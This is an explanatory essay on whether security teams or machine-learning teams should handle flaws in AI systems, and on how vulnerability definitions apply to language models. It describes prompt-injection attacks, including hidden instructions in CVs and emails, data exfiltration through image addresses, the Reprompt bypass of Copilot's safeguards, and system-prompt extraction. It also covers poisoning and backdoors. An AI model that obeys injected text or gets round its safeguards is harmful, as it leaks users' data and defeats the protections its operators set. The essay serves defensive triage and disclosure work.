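# Who is responsible for fixing security flaws in machine-learning systems

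## Two ways of handling a flaw in a learned component

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers run a training program on data, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model, until the model's outputs fit the data well enough. Many spam filters, face-recognition locks and chatbots are made this way. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from such training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

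Like all software, learned components have flaws, meaning any undesired behaviour, and attackers can exploit some of them. Two teams in a company could reasonably be responsible for handling these flaws. The security team handles vulnerability reports, security review and incident response. The machine-learning (ML) team collects the data and trains, adapts, evaluates and deploys the model. Each team has an established way of handling flaws, and the two approaches are hard to combine.

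A learned component gives reviewers less to inspect than a traditional one. Developers write a traditional component's logic directly, as *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) points out, whereas a learned component can malfunction on data that its training did not cover. A programmer at an online shop can write a rule that shows an order only to the account that placed it, and anyone who doubts the rule can read it. A trained model contains no such rule to read. Often no document states what the model should do, either. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which used automated driving as its example, found that learned models lack both requirements and design specifications.

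That gap matters as soon as somebody reports a flaw. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a machine-learning bug as an imperfection, whether in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework, that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. If nobody wrote down the required behaviour, two competent people can look at the same output and disagree about whether there is a bug.

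### How attackers make a learned component misbehave

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim, and what the attacker knows and can control.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input rather than the model itself. Altered images have caused object-recognition models to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The attacker does not need to know how the model works internally; being able to send inputs and see outputs can be enough.

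Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or changes some of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, in some cases only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Researchers demonstrated this against spam filters in 2008. Developers of large models now gather data from across the web. Some datasets are mostly lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and change what it serves. An attacker can also poison a model and offer it to others, and the backdoor can survive further training by a customer.

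In an extraction attack, the attacker sends queries to a model and may recover passages of its training data, work out whether a given person's record was in that data, copy properties of the model, or obtain the operator's private instructions. For some pairings of model and dataset, a small set of fixed requests, one of which asked for every sentence of the conversation, recovered more than 60 per cent of those instructions.

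Language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text, are open to two further attacks. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model reads material containing text, usually written by someone other than the user, and follows that text as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and observe that the victim is often the system's own user.

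The flaw arises because software passes the operator's instructions and the stranger's document to the model as one sequence. The model predicts what comes next from all of it, and nothing inside the model reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should process.

The NIST taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it is harder to maintain inside a company, where the same model produces both accidental errors and errors caused by an attacker.

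### A report about a shop's email assistant

A hypothetical online shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies. The shop bought the language model from a supplier, and its own developers wrote the software around it. When an email arrives, the software combines the shop's standing instructions and the email into one text and passes it to the model. If the model outputs a request for an order, the software fetches the record and adds it to the text. The model then produces a reply, and the software sends it.

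A researcher tells the shop that text hidden in an email, for instance white letters on a white background, can make the assistant send one customer's order details to another. The attack worked in 6 of 100 attempts, an attack success rate of 6 per cent.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar case, in which injected text could get a model inside an email client to forward chosen messages to an attacker's inbox or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list.

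It helps to distinguish the model from the system that contains it, since people in the shop will call both "the AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI model" only for the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for those parameters and everything around them, which includes preprocessing software, sensors, logical rules and hardware. The shop bought a model and built a system around it. The researcher's email is about the system and doesn't specify which part to change.

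### The route through the security team

If the report reaches the security team, its members will want to know whether they have a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a long-standing clearing house for such reports, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. People disagree about which flaws in models the term covers. We assume for now that the team accepts the report.

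*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) divides the handling of a vulnerability into six parts: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. In this case the researcher has already done the discovery. At intake, an analyst logs the report and gives it a priority, usually with the help of a severity score. Triage, which is deciding whether the report is valid, how urgent it is and who handles it, starts at intake and continues into analysis, where somebody repeats the attack, looks for the root cause and develops a countermeasure. Coordination means telling those who need to know before the public does, in this case perhaps the model's supplier. Disclosure is the public announcement, often under a CVE identifier, which is the vulnerability's number in a public catalogue. Response means finding and repairing every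 affected system.

Much of the work of handling vulnerabilities in ordinary software relies on version numbers. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner finds that a web server runs Apache version 2.2.31, a lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the operator installs a newer one. The newer version is a fix, a change that removes the vulnerability. When no fix is available or practical, the team uses a mitigation, which makes an attack less likely or less harmful but leaves the vulnerability in place. A common mitigation is disconnecting a service from the internet.

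If the shop's leak had come from an order page that didn't check who was making the request, the whole sequence might take an afternoon. A developer would add the check, and the analyst would repeat the researcher's request to confirm that the page rejects it. The page would reject the same request every time after that, so the team could close the report.

### The route through the ML team

If the ML team received the same report, its members would instead start by asking how often the failure happens and on what kind of email.

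They collect the researcher's emails, write variations on them, and run the assistant on all of them to get an error rate. They set part of the collection aside as a test set and use the rest to retrain the model or, since the shop did not make this one, to adapt it in whatever way the supplier permits. Then they run the old and new versions on the new test set, to see whether the leak has become rarer, and on the established test set of everyday customer emails, to see whether the replies have got worse. If the leak falls from 6 in 100 to 1 in 100 and the replies are no worse, the new version goes live. This approach treats the flaw as a model-quality problem, an error rate to lower through better data, training or evaluation.

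A team can reasonably judge a component that learned from examples by how often it is right, since nobody expects it to be right every time. O'Reilly's *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, a chapter for practitioners, says that error or accuracy on held-out test data has been the standard way to judge models for decades, but warns that an overall score of this kind reveals almost nothing about security vulnerabilities.

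The ML team also cannot simply reuse the security team's method of checking a repair. Japkowicz and Boukouvalas (2024) find in *Industrial-Strength Evaluation* that software testing does not transfer straightforwardly to machine learning, because learning algorithms are non-deterministic. The researcher's email may cause the system to leak an order on the first attempt and to reply harmlessly on the next nine.

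### Where the routes clash

The security team wants to know when the flaw will be gone, but the ML team can only offer to reduce how often it causes a leak. Cutting the rate from 6 per cent to 1 per cent makes a large difference to an honest customer, but an attacker who can send unlimited emails mostly just needs to send more of them. If attempts are independent, 50 emails at a 6 per cent success rate give a chance of 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, of at least one leak. At 1 per cent, 50 emails still give a chance of about 40 per cent, and 300 emails give about 95 per cent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will need fewer emails.

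The error rate also depends on who picks the inputs. A test set represents the emails the shop expects to receive, so it doesn't cover the unexpected ones an attacker sends. Spring and colleagues consider whether an acceptable rate of false positives or false negatives could count as a security policy, which an attacker would violate by submitting inputs that are otherwise rare. This would join the two routes, though they concede that security analysts find it hard to reason about a probabilistic policy.

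David C thinks the ML team may never drive the rate to zero for prompt injection. He compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection at the root by having the database treat whatever the visitor typed purely as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, so its owner has to manage prompt injection as a continuing risk. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that supports this view: for any behaviour to which a model gives a probability above zero, some prompt exists that brings it out. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, and they add that testing can still make an attack require more resources than many attackers will spend. The ML team's work therefore has value, even though it does not produce what the security team means by a fix.

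Even a good mitigation fits poorly into a process designed for patches. Musser and colleagues, summarizing a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials, note that "patching" a model may mean retraining it at considerable expense, may make it worse on harmless inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Some companies update their models constantly or run many locally adapted copies. An attack or defence that works on one version may then not work on another, which makes version numbers less useful for looking up vulnerabilities. The workshop participants expected companies to rely more on mitigation and to leave systems with known vulnerabilities running more often.

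Some of the friction comes only from habit and vocabulary. To researchers who attack models, a "threat model" is usually a mathematical statement of what the attacker may do, such as changing an image by no more than a set amount. Operational security staff use the same term for findings about what attackers actually do. Spring and colleagues also found that security researchers generally warn the vendor before publishing, while those who study attacks on models tended to publish without warning anyone. Both differences were visible in 2020, and people can unlearn them, but the lack of a final patch is a property of the technology, at least for now.

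The two ways have been combined at least once. CVE-2019-8760 records a vulnerability in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, and lists improved machine-learning models as the fix. The entry looks like any other, with a number, a product and a repair. Apple had released no details of its response when Spring and colleagues wrote, so outsiders could not tell whether the new models removed the flaw or made it rarer.

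### Why each team could pass the flaw to the other

The shop's security analyst has reproduced the leak but cannot find a faulty line of code. The software joined the texts, fetched the order and sent the reply, exactly as its developers wrote it to do. There is no newer version to install. If, as David C argues, language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, the analyst may even doubt that the attacker crossed one. The model gives a bad output 6 times in 100, so the analyst may see the leak as a problem for the team that deals with bad outputs.

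The ML engineer takes the opposite view because the assistant is doing well on every measure the ML team tracks. If one incoming email in 10,000 carried the hidden text, the leak would affect 6 emails in every million, far too few to noticeably change an accuracy score.

The replies to ordinary customers are as good as they were last month. Only an outside attacker can trigger the flaw, and the security team is responsible for dealing with outside attackers. The engineer also cannot retrain the model, because it belongs to a supplier.

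The engineer also argues, with good reason, that the model could leak another customer's order only because the shop's software would fetch any order named in the model's output. David C passes on a simple rule: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, an email from a stranger could not have exposed someone else's order, however the model responded to it. The engineer sees this as a missing access check, a kind of defect that security teams have always dealt with.

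The analyst is right that nobody can patch the model's tendency to follow hidden text, and the engineer is right that the surrounding software gave the model access to data it could leak. But the shop's security team can close the report as a model-quality problem, and its ML team can close it as a security bug. The assistant will then go on answering email with the same access to every order. Interview studies offer some evidence of how often real companies get stuck this way.

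## Deciding whether a flaw is a vulnerability

Before the shop can decide who should repair the assistant, it has to decide whether the researcher has reported a vulnerability. Security bodies, vendors and researchers have proposed several ways to tell vulnerabilities from other flaws, and these lead to different conclusions about some of the most common reports about language models.

### The policy a learned component can break

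Under the CERT Coordination Center's definition, a vulnerability allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, and it can have many causes. Spring and colleagues quote the definition's list of causes, which includes software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. So the shop's analyst cannot reject the report just because no line of code is faulty, since letting a model that reads strangers' emails fetch any order was a design decision.

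An implicit policy is harder to identify for a learned component than for ordinary software, where people infer it from what the product is for. Few shops publish a rule against strangers running programs on their servers, but nobody would excuse a break-in because the rule was missing. For a learned component, people can infer the policy from several things, and the results conflict.

The shop's promise to its customers is the easiest policy to apply. Customers expect that nobody else can see their orders, whether a written rule or a trained model handles the request. An assistant that sends one customer's order details to another breaks that promise, and people can recognize this without understanding the model.

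A component's purpose can also imply a policy. A company buys a malware detector to keep malicious files out, so a reliable way of getting them past the detector looks like a violation of that policy. Such flaws have not been handled consistently. Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) reports that CERT issued a vulnerability note but the flaw did not receive a CVE identifier.

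It is harder to tell whether the rules that a developer trains into a chatbot are security rules. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write insults. A user who gets an insult out of it has broken a rule, but the CERT definition offers no way to tell whether that rule concerns security. Spring and colleagues considered a tolerated error rate as a possible policy, but this is even harder to apply because no single output can violate it.

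A written policy does not always help. Cattell and Ghosh give the example of Facebook's models for catching hate speech, spam and harassment, which work alongside human reviewers under a complicated rulebook. An outsider who finds a wrong decision can't easily tell whether the system departed from the rulebook or made an understandable mistake in applying it.

The CVE programme has deliberately left open what counts as a vulnerability. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quoted in 2020, an issue must count if the product's owner considers it a vulnerability. It should count if a numbering authority, an organization allowed to issue CVE identifiers, determines that it violates the product's security policy. It may count if the authority has only received a report of a new vulnerability with a negative impact. The owner's agreement is therefore enough, but an issue may still count without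 it. Cattell and Ghosh cite a narrower definition from the same programme, which requires an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. These are the traditional aims of security, and they mean keeping data secret, keeping it unaltered and keeping the service running.

### Microsoft's test of a crossed boundary

Microsoft looks for evidence that someone crossed a security boundary, a line between users, data or privileges that the system is supposed to enforce. This is a more specific test than whether an attacker broke a policy. For example, Microsoft's severity classification for online services describes the tenant, the separate area that a service gives to each customer organization, as the uppermost logical security boundary. An attacker in one tenant who uses a server flaw to reach any other tenant's data has crossed that boundary.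 A tester can check for this with two accounts.

For language models, Microsoft distinguishes between a changed output and a security impact. Microsoft (2025) accepts that indirect prompt injection is a risk whenever an attacker controls part of the input to a model trained to follow instructions. But manipulating the output leads to a security impact only in some cases. One of the most widely reported impacts is exfiltration, in which the attacker makes the system send out the user's data. Microsoft also separates security vulnerabilities from harmful generated content on its classification page for AI systems.

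An attacker can cross a boundary without stealing anything, by altering what another person's AI assistant tells them. Microsoft found many real attempts at what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The attacker publishes a link that opens an AI assistant with a prefilled request to remember a preference, for instance for a certain company. Someone who clicks the link may later ask for neutral advice and get a biased answer. Microsoft describes such an assistant as compromised, although no data leaves the account.

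The boundary test is practical because two people who disagree about a model can often still agree on whose data went where. Its weakness is that the vendor draws the boundaries. If the vendor of a language model states that the model does not separate instructions from data, hidden text crosses no boundary inside the model, however much damage follows. The shop's analyst got stuck at this point. The analyst can resolve this by looking for the boundary in the shop's system, where one customer is not supposed to have access to another's orders.

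### Flaws that need a sample to prove them

Cattell and Ghosh start from the fact that people expect models to make mistakes, which both definitions leave aside. A user who reports that a spam filter missed one email has told its maker very little. Even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is much more useful, because fixing the problem may take more than the next scheduled retraining.

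They conclude that an issue in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. The reporter has to show the failure across a fair collection of cases, since a single screenshot may only reflect the model's ordinary error rate. The threshold varies because some outcomes are unacceptable even once, while others become an issue only when they add up over billions of data points, so somebody has to judge each case.

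Their categories are useful for sorting incoming security reports. An infrastructure report concerns ordinary software around the model, such as a bug in the TensorFlow library, and the existing CVE process can handle it. In a design failure, someone manipulates the input to change the model's output. Better training data does not fix the problem, and all models of a similar type share it. Their earliest example from a production system is a 2003 bulletin-board post describing an easily repeated way to slip spam past a filter called POPFile. Prompt injection also fits this category well. An error report may describe either a one-off mistake within the expected error rate or a systematic error caused by an unintended statistical bias in the model.

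Many of the flaws people want to report in models have nothing to do with security. A model that treats one group of people worse than another may harm many of them without any attacker, and Cattell and Ghosh think there should be a formal way to report such flaws too. They propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which an adjudicator decides whether a reported flaw is valid. The adjudicator would judge it against the model card, a document in which the developer states the model's scope and intent. The card would serve as the written policy that learned components usually lack.

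The proposal depends on evidence to which the two sides have unequal access. Cattell and Ghosh concede that a damning-looking report may reveal no real flaw. They also concede that a vendor may reject a valid report by claiming that the system is operating within its normal limits, which outsiders can't verify. An adjudicator could correct a wrongful rejection only with access to the vendor's data.

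### Whether a vulnerability has to be fixable

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a different distinction in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible problem that meets three conditions. The problem must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to gain meaningful help from it in a way that could reasonably lead to concrete, near-term harm. Finally, a specific and feasible technical fix must exist.

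Most other problems with a model's behaviour are "behavioural flaws", which include flattery of the user, deception, manipulation and hate speech. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards are also in this category. The exceptions are the few most severe, such as universal jailbreaks, which work across a broad range of requests, and weaknesses involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities.

The label determines how Transluce discloses a flaw. It generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first, then generally waits at most 60 days to tell the public if the system is publicly available. For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice. The condition about a fix makes sense here because secrecy gives the developer time to repair the system before attackers learn of the problem. If nobody knows how to repair it, secrecy mostly keeps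 customers from choosing a safer product.

The condition that a vulnerability must be fixable works badly as a general definition outside a disclosure policy. A flaw's status would depend on the state of research, so hidden text that makes a model misbehave would not be a vulnerability today but would become one once somebody found a fix. An owner could also take a dangerous flaw off the security team's list by arguing that it can't be fixed, and that argument is well supported for prompt injection.

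Security practice has never required a flaw to be fixable to count as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues point to CVE-2004-2761, which records a weakness in MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. An attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint. No patch can prevent this, so the remedy is to stop using MD5 wherever the weakness matters.

Transluce's policy also covers dangerous flaws that nobody can feasibly patch, for example in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Transluce may withhold details of such flaws where publication would mainly benefit malicious actors. Even under this policy, then, a flaw can be dangerous without being fixable. It is better to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability before asking whether a fix exists, since the availability of a fix determines whether to repair the flaw, mitigate it, accept the risk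 or withdraw the system.

### Four reports on Copilot that Microsoft closed

A dispute in January 2026 tested these definitions on real reports. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had reported four issues in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to the company. TecnetOne, a security company whose blog recounts the case, groups them into three kinds. Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. He got past a restriction on file types by converting a forbidden file into plain text, which Copilot accepted and could turn back into the original file during the session. He also ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

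Microsoft judged all of this out of scope under its published criteria. Its statement appears in Mynavi News, a Japanese site summarizing BleepingComputer's report of 6 January. Microsoft said reports can fall out of scope if nobody crossed a security boundary, if the effect stays within the requester's environment, or if the information revealed is low-privilege. It gave these as examples and did not say which applied to each of Russell's reports. TecnetOne is more definite, reporting that the effects were limited to the user's own session and that nobody gained access to other data or higher privileges.

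Other researchers disagreed among themselves. One agreed with Russell that getting around the file restriction was a vulnerability. Another saw only a failure to check input properly, and thought this was still a vulnerability but did not justify pressing the vendor over each instance. Some regarded the behaviour as an unavoidable result of how language models work. One described a Word document with hidden instructions that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That case comes closer to meeting Microsoft's own test than Russell's reports do, because the document's writer can disrupt the session of someone else who opens it.

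Russell replied that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, refused the same inputs, so the fault had to lie in Microsoft's checks and not in language models generally. The comparison is good evidence that a vendor can screen for these inputs. But Microsoft had asked whether Copilot's failure to screen for them let anyone access something they shouldn't, and the comparison doesn't show that it did.

Exposure of the system prompt is probably the weakest of the four as a vulnerability. TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does not consider exposing a system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The exposure becomes serious if the prompt contains sensitive data, if the operator relies on it to enforce a security rule, or if reading it helps an attacker get around controls or gain privileges. An attacker can often infer the prompt's rules anyway by talking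 to the assistant.

The file restriction is a better test because the definitions give different results. According to TecnetOne, assistants such as Copilot restrict certain file types for security reasons. If so, Russell violated an explicit security policy, and the bypass is a vulnerability under the CERT definition, though perhaps a trivial one. Under Microsoft's test it isn't a vulnerability, because he affected only his own session. Both conclusions are consistent with the facts. Microsoft's position would be easier to accept if the company also explained what the restriction protects, since a restriction that doesn't need to be enforced could be removed.

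### A Copilot report that Microsoft patched

In the same month, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which the security firm Varonis found and named Reprompt. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes the three techniques the attack combined. A link to Copilot can include a request in its address, which Copilot runs as soon as the user clicks. Copilot's safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request, so the attacker instructed it to do everything twice. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, each based on what it had already revealed.

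The victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link. Varonis' *Reprompt* stresses that the attack needed no plugins and no further interaction with Copilot, and the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. The attacker could use the server to query Copilot about where the user lived or which files the user had opened that day. The flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise version.

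Reprompt had much the same technical cause as Russell's prompt injections. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces it to the model's inability to tell a user's instructions from those that arrive in a request. But Russell made Copilot misbehave in his own session, while the Reprompt attacker took data from someone else's. Microsoft's two decisions are therefore consistent under its boundary test, though they look arbitrary if you compare only the techniques.

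A user who got past a safeguard in a private session by asking for everything to be done twice would have something like Russell's file bypass, and Microsoft might well close the report. Varonis combined the trick with a link that an outsider could send, which made it part of a theft. A triage analyst who receives a report of a bypassed safeguard should therefore ask whether a stranger could trigger the bypass and whether it would complete an attack that currently fails at that step.

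Microsoft patched Reprompt even though nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. The patch did not end this family of attacks. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes the third Copilot flaw that the firm disclosed in 2026, which again began with a request carried in a link. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. A vendor can evidently close individual routes to a user's data, and record them as vulnerabilities, while the weakness they share remains.

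### Whether prompt injection is itself the vulnerability

Researchers disagree about whether that shared weakness is itself a vulnerability. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter who once thought it was, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that it is usually just a way to deliver an attack. He estimates that in about 95 per cent of cases, the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after it has read the attacker's text.

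His examples come from an application that lets a user chat with their own email. An attacker can send the user a message that instructs the model to include an image in its summary, with the inbox's private contents written into the image's web address. When the victim's browser requests the image, it sends those contents to the attacker. The attacker can also instruct the model to email them a copy of the summary, if the application can send email, or to send the data in a web request, if it can make one.

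The injected text is nearly the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. Developers can load images only from trusted sites, require the user to approve outgoing email, or stop the model from opening addresses the user did not supply. Thacker complains that some companies close such reports as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". A company that does this may fix the image flaw and leave the email flaw in place. He asks researchers to name the actual bug, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

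Thacker makes an exception for a model that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker could write text into the logs that makes the model ignore a real threat. No access check prevents a missed alert, and having a person review every log would defeat the purpose of the model, so he accepts that the injection is itself the vulnerability. As with Cylance's malware detector, the model's judgement is the only protection.

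In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) argues against Thacker that it is one. He compares the model to the Pope, who has to walk through crowds to do his job. Being close to thousands of people is a vulnerability whatever weapon an attacker brings, even if the Pope's guards accept the risk. Calling it just part of the job would discourage people from looking for another way to do the job. Miessler thinks that calling prompt injection a vulnerability similarly keeps people looking for designs that would remove it.

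He also draws a parallel with SQL injection. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, he argues, because the database can't distinguish the structure of a query from the data a user supplied. A language model confuses instructions and data in the same way, so he concludes that the same label should apply.

The parallel with SQL injection supports Miessler's narrower claim that a confusion between instructions and data deserves to be called a vulnerability, but on where to file the bug, it is closer to Thacker's view. A tester who finds SQL injection normally reports it as a flaw in the web application that built the query unsafely, and the application's developers fix it. Nobody expects the maker of the database to do so.

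Two weeks after Miessler's post, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the centre's warning against the comparison. He calls it dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy. Security staff who know web applications may expect a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and may trust a product that claims to stop the attack. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can normally fix such a flaw, but David C doubts they can fix it in a language model.

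Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the text a language model reads can use any tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

Miessler and David C disagree less than their positions suggest. In a note to his post, Miessler concedes that prompt injection is worse than SQL injection because ordinary language has no equivalent of the database's protection. He uses the comparison to classify the problem, while David C objects to what people infer from it about the fix. David C also calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability. He says it occurs when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted text and then treat the model's response as if a boundary had separated the two. He therefore agrees with Miessler that it is a vulnerability and with Thacker that the problem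 lies in the application.

One way to decide between them case by case is to extend an older CVE rule, which Spring and colleagues explain. When many products share a specification, such as a communications protocol, the specification gets a single identifier only if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, the flaw belongs to each product that used it insecurely. The shop could have used its model more safely by limiting order lookups to the customer who wrote the email, so the leak belongs to the shop's system. The reader of security logs has no comparable option, so its flaw belongs to the model, or to the decision to use one.

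Companies receive many reports that show only a successful injection, and Miessler agrees that a bounty programme may reasonably require a specific attack with a specific effect. A team looking after the whole system should still keep the general weakness on its list of risks.

### Questions for a disputed report

These positions can be reduced to five questions that a triage analyst can put to any report.

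1. Whose policy did the behaviour break, and is it a policy about security?
2. Which boundary between users, data or privileges did somebody cross?
3. Who suffers the harm: the person who caused the behaviour, or somebody else?
4. Does the harm need an adversary, or does it happen in ordinary use?
5. Can another person repeat the behaviour, and how often does it occur?

On the last question, an attack can be repeatable without working every time. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory from a security company, describes an attack that put instructions to a coding assistant in a file's name. Tenable reported that the method did not work on every attempt and still called it a vulnerability. An attacker can try again after a failure, but a claim about ordinary errors needs a fair sample.

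The email assistant's leak is easy to classify as a vulnerability if the shop considers the system rather than the model. The policy is the shop's promise to keep orders private, and the boundary is between customers. The person harmed did nothing to cause the leak, and an adversary has to plant the text that triggers it. The attack succeeded in 6 of 100 independent attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 12 per cent, but the exact rate doesn't affect the decision because even one leaked order is too many.

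Suppose that a customer gets the assistant to reply with an obscene poem. The policy here is a rule about content, which the shop or its supplier may or may not regard as security. The customer crosses no boundary and receives only what they asked for. The customer is an adversary of a sort and may be able to repeat the trick every time. If the reply contained working instructions for a serious attack on other people, the answer to the third question would change, but the answer to the second would not.

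For the biased classifier, suppose the shop also uses a model to hold back orders that look fraudulent, and the model wrongly holds back honest customers' orders three times as often in one district as in others. This breaks a policy of fairness, and perhaps the law. Nobody crosses a boundary and no adversary is involved, but the harm falls on people who did nothing to cause it. A single delayed order is little evidence of bias, so the shop would have to compare error rates across districts.

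| Definition | Leaked order | Jailbreak in the user's own session | Biased fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT's policy violation | Vulnerability | Depends on whether the content rule is a security policy | Not a vulnerability unless the bias breaks a security policy |
| Microsoft's boundary test | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| Cattell and Ghosh | Valid report, since one case is unacceptable | Design failure, often low priority | Systematic error that deserves disclosure |
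| Transluce | Security vulnerability if the missing access check is the reported problem | Behavioural flaw, with exceptions for the most severe | Behavioural flaw |

The entries for the leaked order agree only because of how the report describes the leak. If the description is "the assistant can fetch and send any customer's order", the fix is an access check, and Transluce's condition about a feasible fix holds. Had the researcher written "the model obeys hidden text" instead, that condition would probably fail, and the same emails would count as evidence of a behavioural flaw. Thacker's advice to name the actual bug therefore affects the classification as well as the repair.

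For the jailbreak, the definitions differ on whether a rule about content can be a security policy, and more testing of the model won't settle that. The shop has to decide in advance and write its decision down. Transluce's answer, which depends on how severe and how general the jailbreak is, seems the most workable because it reserves the security process for cases where strangers could be harmed.

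The classifier's bias could also become a vulnerability without any change to the model. If the classifier flags too much in one district, it may flag too little in another, and a fraudster who discovers this can have stolen goods sent there. The bias would then be a way to bypass a security control, much like the method for getting past Cylance's detector. An analyst who passes the fairness complaint to the ML team should ask for the false-positive and false-negative rates before closing the security report.

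## Rating the flaw and recording it

Once the shop's analyst accepts the leak as a vulnerability, someone has to decide how urgent it is, which team's queue it joins and where to record it. The choice of queue can determine who fixes it. If a company's rules send every complaint about a model's output to the people who train the model, the security team may never see the complaints that involve attacks.

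Some vendors publish the rules they use. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for AI flaws, and Google publishes a list of what it pays outsiders who report them.

### How Microsoft's list of attacks became a severity scale

Microsoft calls its severity scale a "bug bar". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it that lists nine threats to machine-learning systems, including poisoned training data, stolen models and altered inputs. They covered only malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix. They gave no severities, so an analyst could use the list to name an attack but not to decide which attack to deal with first.

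The list includes attacks that don't break any access rules. For instance, trolls could misuse a word until an automated filter banned it, shutting out legitimate users whose names matched it. This attack makes the classifier worse, which an ML team would recognize as the kind of problem it handles.

In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added severity ratings and stricter conditions for reports. Someone who reports an altered input has to show that the alteration consistently produces wrong outputs and has a security impact. Injected text counts only if it substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Someone who reports poisoning has to show that it caused an effect in the finished model, such as a backdoor that survives training and is triggered by specific inputs. If a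 manipulated response reaches only the attacker, Microsoft treats the report as out of scope and suggests sending it to the product's feedback channel. The rating rises if other people see the response or if the product uses it to make decisions about them.

In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability, but its current classification excludes it. Judging an old decision therefore requires checking which version applied at the time. In May, Microsoft (2026) said it was leaving its bug bar unchanged for now, even though people were discovering vulnerabilities faster.

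### What raises a rating at Microsoft

Microsoft rates a prompt injection flaw Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. On that scale, Reprompt, the Copilot attack that began with one click on a link, would be Important. The same two levels apply to altered inputs, such as a doctored image.

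Microsoft also lists a weaker impact, in which the attacker only influences the output, but assigns it no severity. The attempts to make an assistant remember a preference for a certain company seem to fall into this category, since they steal no data and perform no privileged action. This is a gap in the scale, because biased advice also harms the user who receives it.

Another category covers attacks in which someone queries a model normally and infers secret information from its answers. The attack counts only if the attacker can be confident enough in the inference, and its severity depends on how sensitive the information is.

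| What the attacker infers | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Overall properties of the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Sensitive attributes of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's input to the model | Important | Low | Low |
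| The model itself, as a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |

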